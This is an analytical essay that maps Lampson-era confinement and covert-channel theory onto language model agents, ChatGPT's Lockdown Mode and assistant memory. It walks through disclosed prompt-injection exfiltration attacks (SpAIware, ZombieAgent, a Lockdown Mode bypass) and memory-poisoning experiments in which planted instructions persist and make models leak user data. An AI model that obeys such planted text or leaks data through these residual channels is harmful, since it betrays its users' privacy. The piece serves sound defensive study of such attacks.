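# Residual covert channels in capability-restricted language model agents

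## Confinement, covert channels and agents that read untrusted text

A covert channel is a path by which a program passes information in violation of the system's security policy. Computer scientists began studying these channels in the 1970s, when many people's programs ran on one shared machine and some of those programs handled secrets. The same concern now applies to language model agents, assistants such as ChatGPT that read a person's email and files, fetch web pages and act on that person's behalf. An attacker who wants the private data can plant instructions in a web page or email and hope that the agent follows them. Vendors have responded in part by cutting or narrowing the agent's outside connections, which puts it in much the same position as the programs that first raised the concern.

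### Lampson's confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, describes a customer who runs someone else's program, the service, on private data. The service might, for example, calculate income tax. Protection systems of the time could already stop the service from accessing files the customer had not given it, but it could still harm the customer in two ways. It might do its job badly, in which case the customer at least has the wrong answers as evidence, or it might send the data to the service's owner, usually without leaving the customer any evidence. The confinement problem is how to prevent any service from leaking data this way, including one built to do so.

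Lampson's list of possible leaks starts with crude ones. The service can remember the data until its owner next calls it. It can write a file in the owner's directory, create a temporary file that the owner may read, or send a message to a process that the owner runs. It can hide information in the bill for its work. It can open and close a file while the owner's program tests whether the file is locked, so the lock acts as a yes-or-no signal. It can also vary how hard the machine works while the owner's program watches the performance change. This last channel is noisy and may be very slow, but Lampson points out that a suitable code will get the information through as long as the effect on performance is not zero.

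Forbidding a confined program to keep memory between calls or to call any other program would stop all this, but Lampson dismisses the rule as "quite impractical". Even a request to the operating system to open a file can carry information, as the lock shows, and a program relies on the operating system without making a request whenever the system moves memory to disk or allocates processor time. The customer therefore has to trust part of the system, which later writers call the trusted computing base, the hardware and software that must work correctly for the security policy to hold. Its builders would have to list every channel through it and block each one, and Lampson doubts that a rigorous way to find them all exists for any but the simplest systems. Blocking might mean slowing programs down or generating pointless disk traffic. If that overhead is too high and the customer can tolerate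 some leakage, Lampson suggests limiting how much information the channels can carry instead.

### Storage, timing and side channels

The terminology has changed since 1973, when Lampson used "covert" only for routes not intended for communication, such as the machine's workload, and put stored data and the service's bill in separate classes. According to Millen's retrospective from the end of the 1990s, *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, storage channels and timing channels now both count as covert, while data smuggled inside a permitted message is called information hiding. The broader definition of "covert" comes from the US Defense Department's criteria for evaluating trusted systems, and Gligor (1993) builds on it in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*.

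In a storage channel, one party changes a stored value and another reads it, directly or indirectly. For example, if two programs share a disk quota, one can fill it, and the other learns this when it tries to save something and fails, even though no file has passed between them. Millen first heard of this method from the designer of an experimental secure kernel (the core of an operating system), just after finishing a mathematical proof that the kernel satisfied the standard formal model of military secrecy. Presumably the model did not treat the quota as something that anyone wrote or read.

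In a timing channel, one party affects how long something takes and another measures the delay. For example, programs on one processor take turns, and the next program can tell from its wait whether the previous one used nearly all of its turn or only a little. Gligor notes that such channels appear in any system whose programs share hardware, however its designers specify the trusted software. Gligor also concedes that storage and timing channels are not fundamentally different in theory, and keeps the distinction only because the official criteria use it.

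A side channel leaks information through observable behaviour, such as timing or message size, without a cooperating sender. Proctor and Neumann (1992) describe one in *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, though they don't use the term. On a computer that handles several levels of secrecy, an ordinary user may be able to see how busy the machine is at the secret levels. A sudden increase in secret work can be useful information, even though nobody planted a program to signal it.

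Ordinary permitted outputs differ in that the policy allows them and both ends know they are messages, but they often have room for more information than their purpose requires. Lampson's example is the bill for a service. The service's owner must get a copy, so nobody can forbid it, and the service can encode the customer's data in the figures. Restricting the form of the bill cuts the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits". Eliminating it takes stronger measures, and Lampson proposes letting the customer dictate the bill, as in a purchase order, with the service free to refuse the job.

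### Bits and capacity

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A six-digit login code holds about twenty bits, because twenty such questions are enough to pick one number out of a million. A channel's capacity is the highest rate at which it can carry information without error, measured in bits per second. Older texts also call this bandwidth, which Gligor admits misuses a term from analogue communication.

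The words "without error" matter because most channels are noisy. For example, a third program using the processor will disturb the timing that two others rely on to communicate. Repeating the message overcomes noise but takes longer. Proctor and Neumann give the example of a channel that carries one bit every thousand seconds with 75 per cent accuracy. A spy who wants a single yes-or-no answer gets a first reading after about seventeen minutes, but needs about eighteen readings, which take about five hours, to be 99 per cent sure of it.

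The danger of a slow channel depends on the size of the secret. Millen's example is a 512-bit encryption key, which a channel of one bit per second would leak in under nine minutes. The same channel would need about three months to leak a megabyte of documents. Proctor and Neumann argue that low capacity does not excuse a channel in most installations, because it delays a compromise without preventing it. They allow an exception for data that stops being secret before the channel could deliver it.

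### The model in the place of the untrusted program

An agent is built around a language model, which takes in text and produces text. The model's context is everything it has to work from at a given moment, including the user's request, the vendor's standing instructions, and the emails and pages it has read so far. Tools let the model act. Software around it picks a request out of its output and runs a search, opens a file or sends a message. Many agents also have a memory, which carries information from one conversation to the next, and a display, which turns the model's output into formatted text, links and pictures on the user's screen. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) analyses a design in which a runtime monitor checks every tool call and allows or denies it. Dongol treats the monitor as trusted and assumes that an attacker may steer the model.

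The steering works by prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content a model reads and the model follows them as if its user had given them. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term in 2022 by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Willison (2025) complains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that people often confuse prompt injection, whose victim is the user, with jailbreaking, in which users themselves get a model to break its vendor's rules.

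David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that comparing the two attacks misleads defenders. A database engine can keep commands and data apart, and SQL injection became rare once programmers used that separation. A language model has no such boundary, because it predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never go away entirely, and prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a helper that an outsider can trick into misusing its privileges.

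*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 indirect prompt injection attempts against 13 leading models. About 3 per cent of the attempts (8,648) succeeded, with at least one success against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models now have successors, and the seventeenfold spread suggests that vendors can do a good deal to improve resistance. Even a low success rate is a risk, however, because an attacker can send many emails and needs only one to work.

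In Lampson's terms, the user is the customer, the model is the service, and the attacker takes the place of the service's owner. The attacker's job has become easier in one respect. Millen explains that covert channels are hard to exploit because the attacker must first implant a Trojan horse, a hostile program that passes for a harmless one. That program must then find the sensitive data, encode it and leak it slowly while a second program listens. With an agent, the attacker may need only an email to plant hostile instructions. The model can already find data and rewrite it in another form, because its user needs it to do so, but the attacker still needs a way to receive the result.

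Leaks are harder to define for agents, because a useful agent gives some information away on purpose. In one of Dongol's examples, Alice lets her agent send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. An email containing the instruction "send your calendar" hijacks the agent, but the sender learns only what a genuine meeting request would have revealed. If the email also asks for a private reset code and the agent includes it in the reply, the agent has leaked the code, because the task would never have released it. Under Dongol's general test, an agent is secure if it reveals only what an otherwise identical agent would reveal if its model never obeyed untrusted text.

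Timing can leak information here, as it did on shared processors. In another example, Alice approves the exact wording of a reply, but a planted instruction makes the agent try to send a piece of private data first. The monitor allows this only if the data is identical to the approved reply. The attacker receives the same message in either case, but it arrives one step sooner if the two match, so the attacker can tell from the timing whether they do.

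### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

According to Willison, the danger arises when an agent meets three conditions: it has access to private data, it reads content that a stranger could have written, and it can communicate with the outside in a way that could carry the data off. Transferring private data to someone not entitled to it is called exfiltration. An email assistant meets the first two conditions by opening the inbox, since anyone can send email to it. For the third, Willison counts a request to another company's service, the loading of an image, and even a link that the user might click.

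These conditions often occur together. Willison lists fourteen products in which people had demonstrated the attack between April 2023 and February 2025, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Anthropic's Claude app for iOS. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of these vulnerabilities, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave, without solving the injection itself. All fourteen cases predate Lockdown Mode, the optional ChatGPT setting that OpenAI introduced in 2026 to limit outbound connections.

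Defenders restrict the third condition, a way to send data out, because a useful agent usually needs the other two. An assistant must see private data to sort someone's mail, and most of that mail is untrusted text. Willison (2026) calls the way out "by far the easiest leg to restrict" if the system is to stay useful. It is also the condition that ordinary software can enforce. A filter for malicious text cannot cover every possible phrasing, and Willison remarks that the 95 per cent detection rate some products advertise is a failing grade in web security. A rule that blocks a connection works the same way whatever the model has read. David C likewise advises developers to rely on "deterministic (non-LLM) safeguards" that constrain what the system can do, and OpenAI gives the same reason for its own setting in *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026).

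Covert channels become a practical concern only once an agent has lost its direct ways of sending data out. Gligor argues that they have no meaning except under a nondiscretionary policy. The main kind is a mandatory policy, in which the system enforces rules on information flow that users cannot waive. If a hostile program can mail a file to its owner, it makes little difference whether it could also signal through the disk quota. An agent that can browse and send email freely can likewise leak data without a covert channel.

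A lockdown setting has to leave some features on, in full or in part, because an agent without any would be useless. Each retained feature is a possible covert channel if it affects anything an outsider can observe. In its help page *Lockdown Mode*, OpenAI warns that the setting "does not guarantee data exfiltration cannot happen" and lists three places where risk may remain: apps that the user or an administrator has enabled, unforeseen combinations of capabilities, and newly discovered techniques. An administrator can review the enabled apps, but there is no such list for the other two. Someone would have to try to enumerate the channels, and Lampson thought nobody could make that enumeration complete.

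## What ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode removes and what it keeps

OpenAI's description of Lockdown Mode is a starting point for that enumeration because it lists the features that the setting turns off, narrows or leaves alone. OpenAI announced the mode on 13 February 2026 for organisations on its Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers plans. It intended the mode for a small group of users, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and thought most people would not need it. On 4 June it began offering the mode to personal accounts and self-serve Business accounts. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* lists the free plan among those covered.

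Willison (2026) welcomes the June release but infers that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect people against a determined attacker, since they need an optional mode to stop this kind of theft. Willison also quotes OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, who recommends the mode to people with an "elevated risk profile" and concedes that it reduces functionality.

### The features, one by one

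The table follows the newest version of OpenAI's help page. In the table, "Canvas" means the side panel where ChatGPT drafts documents and code.

| Group | Capability | With Lockdown Mode on |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled | Deep research | Unavailable |
| Disabled | Agent mode | Unavailable |
| Disabled | File downloads | ChatGPT cannot download files to analyse, but can still work on files the user uploads |
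| Disabled | Network access for Canvas code | The user cannot approve it |
| Limited | Web browsing | Cached content only; search results may be missing or out of date |
| Limited | Images in ordinary replies | ChatGPT may not display them or retrieve them from the web |
| Limited | Apps | Personal and self-serve Business accounts lose some live access and write actions; in managed workspaces the administrator decides |
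| Unchanged | Memory | Works as before |
| Unchanged | File uploads | Work as before, for images too |
| Unchanged | Conversation sharing | Works as before |
| Unchanged | Image generation | Works wherever the account already has it |
| Unchanged | Use of chats for training | Depends on a separate data setting |

The features in the first two groups can all cause a request to reach a computer that OpenAI does not control. Such a request can carry private data out, regardless of the reply. With cached browsing, ChatGPT reads a copy that OpenAI already holds, and OpenAI states that "no live network requests leave OpenAI's controlled network". According to the announcement, OpenAI disables a feature entirely when it cannot give strong guarantees about the data. Browsing remains in a reduced form because the cache is a safe substitute for live pages. Agent mode presumably has no such substitute,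 since an agent can do little without access to live websites.

Lockdown Mode affects more than the freshness of search results. Mascellino (2026) reports in *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Account Security Controls* that users also lose ChatGPT's shopping agents and the Finances feature, which draws on a user's connected bank accounts. The Canvas restriction matters less than it did in February. According to the *ChatGPT release notes*, OpenAI withdrew Canvas from its then newest models on 28 May and let paying users keep it for a limited time through older ones.

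OpenAI does not explain why it left the third group unchanged. These features do not depend on ChatGPT contacting an outside website during a chat, so a setting that limits outbound requests would not affect them. They still matter for confinement because memory and conversation sharing both store information that someone may read later, like the service on Lampson's list that retains its customer's data.

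File uploads also bring in untrusted text. OpenAI warns that instructions planted in an uploaded file or a cached page can still change what ChatGPT does or make its answer wrong.

### What "deterministic" covers

In its February announcement, OpenAI calls the mode deterministic, meaning that ordinary software applies a fixed rule. No wording of a planted instruction will therefore make ChatGPT fetch a live page. Willison considers it crucial that the restrictions don't rely on an AI system to evaluate them, because a sufficiently devious attack could subvert that system too.

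This strong claim is compatible with OpenAI's warning that data may still get out, because the claim is about how reliably ChatGPT applies a rule, while the warning is about whether the rules cover every route. A perfectly reliable block on live browsing does not stop data from leaving another way. Lampson's doubts were also about covering every route.

OpenAI names three remaining risks, and each gets past the rules differently. Apps are a route that OpenAI deliberately leaves open, at least in managed workspaces. An unforeseen combination would involve features that each look harmless on their own. A new technique would use a route that nobody had listed, or a fault in the software meant to enforce the rule. This third risk has already occurred with Lockdown Mode on. *ChatGPT Lockdown Mode Bypass Exfiltrates Chats Without User Interaction* (2026), by Capstone Technologies Group, reports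 that the security company Check Point found a leak through HTML previews in the desktop app, which OpenAI fixed on 18 September 2026.

The trusted computing base is therefore larger than the word "deterministic" might suggest. It includes the cache, whatever decides which pages belong in it, and the program on the user's computer that displays the reply. A fixed rule can still fail if the code that enforces it is faulty or, for apps, if an administrator chose poorly when setting it.

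### Apps and who can see a side effect

An app connects ChatGPT to another service, such as Gmail, Slack or Google Drive. Some apps use MCP (the Model Context Protocol), a common standard for connecting models to external tools. Read actions fetch information from the service, and write actions change something in it, for example by sending a message or editing a record.

OpenAI makes the choice for users of personal and self-serve Business accounts, but its description of that choice has become vaguer. According to Help Net Security, in June the mode allowed connectors (now called apps) that worked on data already copied to OpenAI, and blocked live connector access and all connector write actions. OpenAI now says that it blocks live access and write actions "when those actions conflict with its security protections". A user cannot tell from the help page whether this describes the same behaviour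 in looser words or means that some live calls now go through.

In managed workspaces, where an organisation runs its members' accounts, Lockdown Mode does not switch off every app. OpenAI says this is because some critical workflows depend on apps. Administrators choose which apps a locked-down member may use and which actions are allowed within each app. To help them choose, OpenAI ranks these options by exfiltration risk.

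| Risk | App action | OpenAI's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| High | Reading from or writing to an untrusted app | Enable only apps you trust |
| High | Writing to a trusted app when many people, or an uncertain set of people, can see the result | The side effect may not be hidden from an attacker |
| Medium | Writing to a trusted app when few people can see the result | Riskier than reading; enable it only if you are confident that everyone who can see the result is trusted |
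| Medium | Reading from a trusted app | Leaves no side effect, but supplies sensitive data that an attacker may want |
| Medium | Searching an index that administrators manage | Avoids some outbound requests, but can still expose sensitive data |

There is no low-risk category. Even the least risky entry, reading from a trusted app, gives the model more private data that another feature might leak.

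The ranking of write actions depends on who can see their side effects. This criterion is very close to the definition of a storage channel. Whether a write can carry data out depends on whether an attacker can observe the change it makes, not on how sensitive the content is or how trusted the company behind the app is.

The risk of posting a message in Slack depends on who can read the channel. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*, Enterprise customers have been able to use ChatGPT inside Slack and Microsoft Teams since 29 September 2026, and everyone in a shared conversation can see its replies. Posting a message would count as a medium risk in a channel of five trusted colleagues and as a high risk if the channel also included outside contractors. The channel's membership may change after the administrator has done the review.

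An administrator who follows this advice also has to consider that an outsider may learn something from a change without being able to read its content, as with the shared disk quota. OpenAI asks administrators to be confident about who sees "any side effect". This is the right standard, but it is hard to meet for someone who knows the other service only as a customer.

OpenAI does not explain why it ranks reading from an untrusted app as high as writing to one. The likely reason is that a live read sends a query to the app's operator. This does little harm if the operator is trusted, but the query itself may leak data to an untrusted operator, so the distinction between reading and writing is no longer useful there.

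The last entry in the table may now apply to very little. When ChatGPT searches an index, it consults a copy that OpenAI holds and does not contact the outside service. Help Net Security reported that in June OpenAI rated connectors of this kind as lower risk for that reason. On 16 October, OpenAI retired the connectors that administrators used to keep such copies up to date, and directed customers to apps that query Google Drive, SharePoint and Microsoft Teams in real time. At the same time, it introduced new controls over the content that some of these apps can reach in Enterprise workspaces. An organisation that had chosen copied data to avoid live requests may now have to choose between live requests and no access, even though nobody changed its Lockdown Mode settings.

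Administrators get some protection against apps that change after approval. According to OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*, when an organisation connects a server itself, ChatGPT keeps a frozen snapshot of the tools and inputs that the administrator approved, and ignores the developer's later additions until an administrator reviews them. On Enterprise and Edu plans, administrators can allow or forbid individual actions, and new actions are off by default. An app approved only for reading thus cannot gain a write action unless an administrator enables it. The snapshot fixes each tool's description, but the developer still controls what the server does with a request.

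### Who can turn it off, and what lies outside it

Whether Lockdown Mode amounts to a mandatory policy depends on the kind of account. In organisations, it is close to mandatory for members who have a Lockdown Mode role. Roles are sets of permissions that a workspace owner assigns to members. OpenAI's *Managing feature access with role-based access control in ChatGPT* explains that ordinary roles add up, so a member has a feature if any of their roles grants it. A Lockdown Mode role overrides the others. If it restricts web search, the member loses web search even when another role allows it, and only an owner can restore it, by removing the member from the Lockdown Mode role.

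Users with personal accounts can turn off Lockdown Mode at any time, either for the whole account or for a single chat. The single-chat option takes two clicks in the message box, and OpenAI says it affects only the current chat. Someone who needs today's news can therefore get it without unlocking the whole account, but the unlocked chat then has only ChatGPT's ordinary protections. OpenAI gives these steps in its instructions for personal and self-serve accounts and does not make clear whether members of managed workspaces can do the same. If they can, administrators cannot rely on the mode to enforce its restrictions.

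Lockdown Mode does not necessarily protect less against prompt injection because a user can switch it off. The untrusted party is the model, and OpenAI describes the switch as a control that a person operates in the interface. As long as the model cannot operate the switch, the restriction is mandatory for the model, even if the user can turn it off.

Lockdown Mode does not affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which has its own settings. The settings panel that OpenAI published with the February announcement lets a developer turn internet access on or off, list the domains that Codex may contact, and choose which HTTP methods it may use (the types of web request, such as fetching a page or submitting a form). OpenAI labels this access "Elevated Risk" and intends to remove the label once security has improved enough for general use.

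Cached browsing in Lockdown Mode is meant to send nothing to any outside site, so it does not matter who runs the site. Codex's list of permitted domains instead lets live requests through to the chosen sites, which is safe only if those sites do not pass anything on to an attacker. The developer who writes the list makes much the same judgement as the administrator who decides which apps to trust. Live access lets Codex read current documentation, which a locked-down ChatGPT may be able to see only in an old copy.

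It is harder to tell whether Lockdown Mode disables OpenAI's newer agents. The help page lists "agent mode" as disabled, but OpenAI has since launched ChatGPT Work (9 July) and "dots" (29 September). Work carries out long tasks across a user's apps and files. Since August, Plus and Pro subscribers have also been able to set it to start a task whenever a new Gmail message arrives, so a stranger's text can reach the model before the user opens a chat. A dot has its own cloud computer and keeps working between conversations.

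OpenAI's help page on Lockdown Mode mentions neither Work nor Codex. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex* tells administrators that they can switch Work off for particular roles and that separate controls govern its browser and network access, but it doesn't explain how these controls interact with Lockdown Mode. The mode may well block these agents, since it blocks their predecessor. Until OpenAI documents this, an administrator who wants to be certain has to set the other controls as well.

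## Memory and shared conversations

Lockdown Mode leaves memory and conversation sharing unchanged, and both keep information after a conversation ends. A memory normally returns only to the same user's assistant, so it can reach an outsider only through another feature. A shared conversation goes directly to other people, but only after the user decides to publish it.

### What an assistant remembers

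OpenAI introduced memory in ChatGPT in February 2024 and extended it to most plans that September, according to *Spyware via Memory Function* (The Hacker News, 2024). Many competitors now offer it too. Of the seven assistants listed in *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026), only Mistral's leaves memory off by default.

OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes two versions of ChatGPT's memory. The older one keeps a list of saved memories, which ChatGPT adds to when the user asks or when it identifies a detail as useful. The newer one keeps a broader summary and updates it continually. Depending on the plan and region, memory can draw on past chats, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail. Jarin and colleagues cite earlier research in which users had initiated 4 per cent of ChatGPT's memory entries, and 28 per cent of entries contained personal information.

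ChatGPT reads from memory when this seems likely to improve a reply. It may also include remembered details in a web search, such as the user's location or diet when looking for a restaurant, so some private data leaves memory by design.

Users see only part of what the assistant remembers. OpenAI warns that the memory summary may omit details, and that the list of sources under a reply may not show everything that shaped it. Jarin and colleagues tried to measure the gap in June and July 2026. In about 3,800 conversations, they gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika the personal details of invented people, then questioned the assistants about them. On average, the memory that a user could inspect held about 20 per cent fewer attributes than the assistants had stored.

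Deleting a remembered fact is also laborious. In ChatGPT, the user has to delete the saved memory, the chat where the fact first came up, and any copies in files or connected apps. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for another 30 days. In the audit by Jarin and colleagues, deleting everything greatly reduced what the five assistants disclosed, but each still disclosed something.

### When memory is a storage channel

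Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, describe memory with two formulas. After session *t* (one conversation or task), the system updates its memory:

M<sub>t</sub> = U(M<sub>t−1</sub>, τ<sub>t</sub>)

Here M is the content of memory, U is whatever procedure writes to it, and τ<sub>t</sub> is everything that happened in the session, including the text of any email or web page the agent read. Before the session begins, the system has already looked up whatever seems relevant to the user's request x<sub>t</sub>:

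c<sub>t</sub> = ρ(M<sub>t−1</sub>, x<sub>t</sub>)

The result c<sub>t</sub> goes into the model's context. One session thus changes a stored value and a later one reads it, as in a storage channel. This is usually harmless because the user wants it. It becomes a covert channel when the policy forbids information from passing between those two sessions.

The sessions that memory connects may differ in trust or permissions. If the agent reads a stranger's email on Monday and helps with a tax return on Friday, memory can carry the stranger's instructions into a conversation the stranger could not have joined. If a user mentions an illness in a private chat and later brings the assistant into a group conversation, memory could reveal the illness to people who should not know about it. An administrative change can also move memories across such a boundary. According to OpenAI's *Memory FAQ (Business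 Version)*, when a user merges a personal account with a Business workspace, the memories merge too.

In an attack, memory can therefore preserve the attacker's instructions between sessions or carry private data, two roles that reports often conflate. Defenders address the first mostly by controlling what gets written to memory, and the second by controlling which sessions can read the data. In both cases the attacker usually still needs a separate way to get data out because, unlike the owner of Lampson's service, an attacker cannot normally open a session with someone else's ChatGPT memory.

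### The two ChatGPT disclosures

In 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that planted instructions could persist in ChatGPT's memory across conversations. According to Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, he told OpenAI in May that text on a website could plant false memories in ChatGPT. OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue, not a security concern. In June, he submitted a complete attack on the macOS app, which planted an instruction in memory for ChatGPT to send the user's messages and its own replies to an outside server. ChatGPT loaded that memory into every new chat, so the theft continued after the user had left the website.

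Memory held only the instructions in this case. The app sent the data directly from each conversation when it loaded an image from the attacker's server. OpenAI closed that route in September 2024 with version 1.2024.247, but Rehberger noted that an untrusted website or document could still write memories.

Radware, a security company, used memory in both roles in an attack it called ZombieAgent. Radware reported it to OpenAI on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December. The attack became public on 8 January 2026, when *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* (Goodin, 2026) covered the disclosure. By then OpenAI had tried to separate memory from connectors, now called apps. According to Radware's *ZombieAgent*, once ChatGPT had used a connector, it could not use memory in the same chat. This stopped a hostile email from writing a memory directly.

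However, the rule still allowed ChatGPT to read memory before using a connector. It also did not treat a shared file as a connector, so instructions in a file could change memory. Radware's file added two standing instructions to memory. One preserved the attacker's control by making ChatGPT fetch and obey an email from the attacker whenever the user wrote a message. The other made ChatGPT save any sensitive information the user revealed, so that it could be stolen later. The data left through web requests.

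According to Goodin, OpenAI's fix restricts which links from emails ChatGPT may open. Like the 2024 fix, it blocks a route for sending data out but does not stop hostile text from reaching memory. That may be a sensible priority, but a planted instruction can remain in memory until someone finds another way to send data out. Both attacks predate Lockdown Mode.

### How reliably planted instructions survive

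Later experiments break the process into stages. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, tested whether a document could make an assistant store a false memory about its user, whether the assistant later retrieved that memory, and whether it acted on it. They used 700 pairs of documents and false memories. Where the model controlled its own memory, GPT-5.5 stored 99.8 per cent of the false preferences and beliefs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 64 per cent. For memories meant to change how an agent uses its tools, GPT-5.5 stored 91.5 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 6.5 per cent.

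Whether planted memories were retrieved and acted on depended heavily on their relevance to the user's new request. When the request was related to a planted memory about tool use, a separate memory manager retrieved it in 94 to 98 per cent of cases, and the models acted on it in 60 to 89 per cent of the cases in which they saw it. For unrelated requests, retrieval fell to between 13 and 18 per cent.

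Pulipaka and colleagues also repeated 25 attacks on the public websites of three assistants. The attacks planted the false memory 24 times on ChatGPT, 24 times on Claude and 22 times on Kimi. The researchers had picked attacks that already worked in the laboratory, so these success rates don't apply to arbitrary attempts. The results do show that real products had this weakness in spring 2026, before OpenAI offered Lockdown Mode to personal accounts.

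Whether a planted instruction affects later sessions also depends on the design of the memory system. Yang and colleagues planted one hostile instruction and followed it through 93 sequences of tasks with each of five memory systems. It affected at least one later session in 15 to 46 per cent of sequences, depending on the system, and in 30 to 71 per cent after they tuned the wording to each system. Mem0, which condenses each session into short facts, often lost the untuned instruction before storing it. Graphiti nearly always stored it but retrieved it in only a third of later sessions. When memory already held about fifty ordinary conversations, agents using one system never acted on the instruction in a later session, while agents using another still did so at some point in 45 per cent of sequences.

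A crowded memory seems to offer less protection when a particular topic triggers the planted instruction. In *Trojan Hippo Bench*, Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated email assistant planted instructions that would take effect only when the user raised a topic such as health or tax. After 100 harmless sessions, the attack still succeeded in 80 to 100 per cent of trials with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 15 to 85 per cent with GPT-5-mini, depending on the type of memory. This is consistent with Pulipaka and colleagues' findings on relevance, since a question about tax, for example, brings back the planted memory.

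All three experiments concern instructions that persist. In the experiment by Das and colleagues, the assistant emailed the message the user had just typed directly to the attacker, so the stolen data did not pass through memory. The assistant could send email freely, which a lockdown setting might have prevented. The models tested also have successors, and the low figures for Claude Sonnet 4.6 suggest that training helps.

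### Memory as a carrier of private data

*HEAMS* (2026) covers 729 tasks in which an assistant had to use some personal details and withhold others. Without memory, the assistant disclosed 1.2 per cent of the details it should have withheld. With each of four common types of memory, it disclosed between 46 and 53 per cent. In a fifth system, a rule that allowed recall only when the task needed it cut disclosure to 17 per cent.

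Jarin and colleagues found the same problem in a commercial product, Gemini. In a proof of concept, it sent stored personal details to an outside email recipient, with a leakage rate of 31.9 per cent. The data came from memory but left by email, so a setting that blocked sending would have stopped the leak even with the details still stored.

A reply can also reveal a memory without mentioning it. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, trained a classifier to guess facts in Claude Opus 4.6's stored memories, such as a health condition, from its replies to routine requests. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect inference scores 1, the classifier scored 0.319, while a judge that looked only for disclosure in the text scored 0.058. This is a side channel, since nobody instructed the model to signal anything. The classifier made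 many mistakes, and an attacker would need to study the same model in advance and then obtain its replies to the victim. Still, a filter that searches the text for the secret cannot catch every leak.

The risk is more direct when several people or agents share one store, because the outsider may then query it. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which a shared search returned one user's memories to another. Separate stores, a filter by owner, or a check on the results before the model sees them could each prevent this. In the system tested in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), search returned forbidden entries in 43.9 per cent of 164 attempts within a group of agents, but in none of 80 attempts to reach another group's entries.

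Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, proposes a rule for an assistant that talks to different people. Each memory carries a list of those present when the assistant recorded it, and the assistant may use it only if everyone now present is on that list:

V(C) ⊆ Aud(F)

The assistant may use a fact F in a conversation C only if everyone who can see the conversation, V(C), belongs to the fact's original audience, Aud(F). A fact from a group chat can therefore come up later in a private chat with one of its members, but a fact from a private chat cannot come up in the group. If the software cannot tell who is present, it uses only public facts. No forbidden fact entered the model's context in 79 synthetic scenarios, though Liu points out that this follows from the rule's construction. The rule also withholds some facts needlessly: if two contacts each told the assistant the same thing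 separately, it cannot mention it when they are together. Nor does the rule stop planted instructions from reaching the owner, who belongs to every audience.

### Shared conversations

A shared conversation is stored state that people outside the account can read once the user publishes a link. Like the bill in Lampson's example, the text ChatGPT wrote may contain more information than the user notices.

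Memory adds to this risk because a reply may include a detail from a different chat. OpenAI leaves the list of memory sources out of shared links, so recipients do not see which chats or emails contributed, but the reply itself can still reveal the detail. Reading the conversation before publishing it should catch plain disclosures. Fairoze and colleagues did not test shared links, but their work gives reason to doubt that such a review catches everything. An attacker using this route would also have to wait for the user to share the right conversation and then obtain the link.

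### What the controls cost

OpenAI offers several ways to limit memory, and administrators can configure many memory and sharing settings separately from Lockdown Mode.

| Control | What it does | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Turning memory off | Stops personalisation from memory | The user must repeat information; past chats remain, and ChatGPT may draw on them if memory comes back on |
| Temporary chat | Never creates or updates memories | Can still read old ones unless the user chooses "Unpersonalized" at the start; saving it makes it a regular chat |
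| Project-only memory | Keeps a project's chats and all other chats from drawing on each other | Useful context does not cross either |
| Review and deletion | Lets the user correct or remove memories | The view is incomplete, and the user must clear each source separately |
| Workspace settings | Let administrators manage memory for each role | Members may lose memory even for harmless work |

An ordinary temporary chat is a good place to open a suspicious file, because nothing in the file can become a memory, but the chat may still read an instruction planted in memory earlier. The unpersonalised version neither reads nor writes memory. OpenAI also has "locked chats", apparently a separate feature from Lockdown Mode. New messages in a locked chat do not personalise regular chats, but the locked chat can read regular memory, so a planted instruction could still affect it.

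Removing memory altogether makes an assistant much less helpful. In *HEAMS*, the assistant was helpful in 95 per cent of tasks with its whole memory in context and in 34 per cent without memory. With the rule that limited recall, it was helpful in 70 per cent of tasks, and 46 per cent of its answers were both helpful and free of leaks, the largest share of any setup tested.

Das and colleagues tested finer restrictions. Storing only the user's own messages cut the attack's success rate on Gemini to between 5 and 10 per cent, but the assistant could no longer reliably recall its own earlier suggestions. Blocking memory writes in any session that had read the inbox cut the rate to at most 5 per cent, but the assistant also forgot useful facts from email. A stricter policy labelled memories from such sessions as untrusted and blocked sending whenever the agent read an untrusted memory or opened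 the inbox. It stopped every attack, but the assistant could no longer read an email and answer it without the user's intervention. Das and colleagues prove that this policy blocks their two-session attack, though their guarantee does not cover covert channels through tool arguments.

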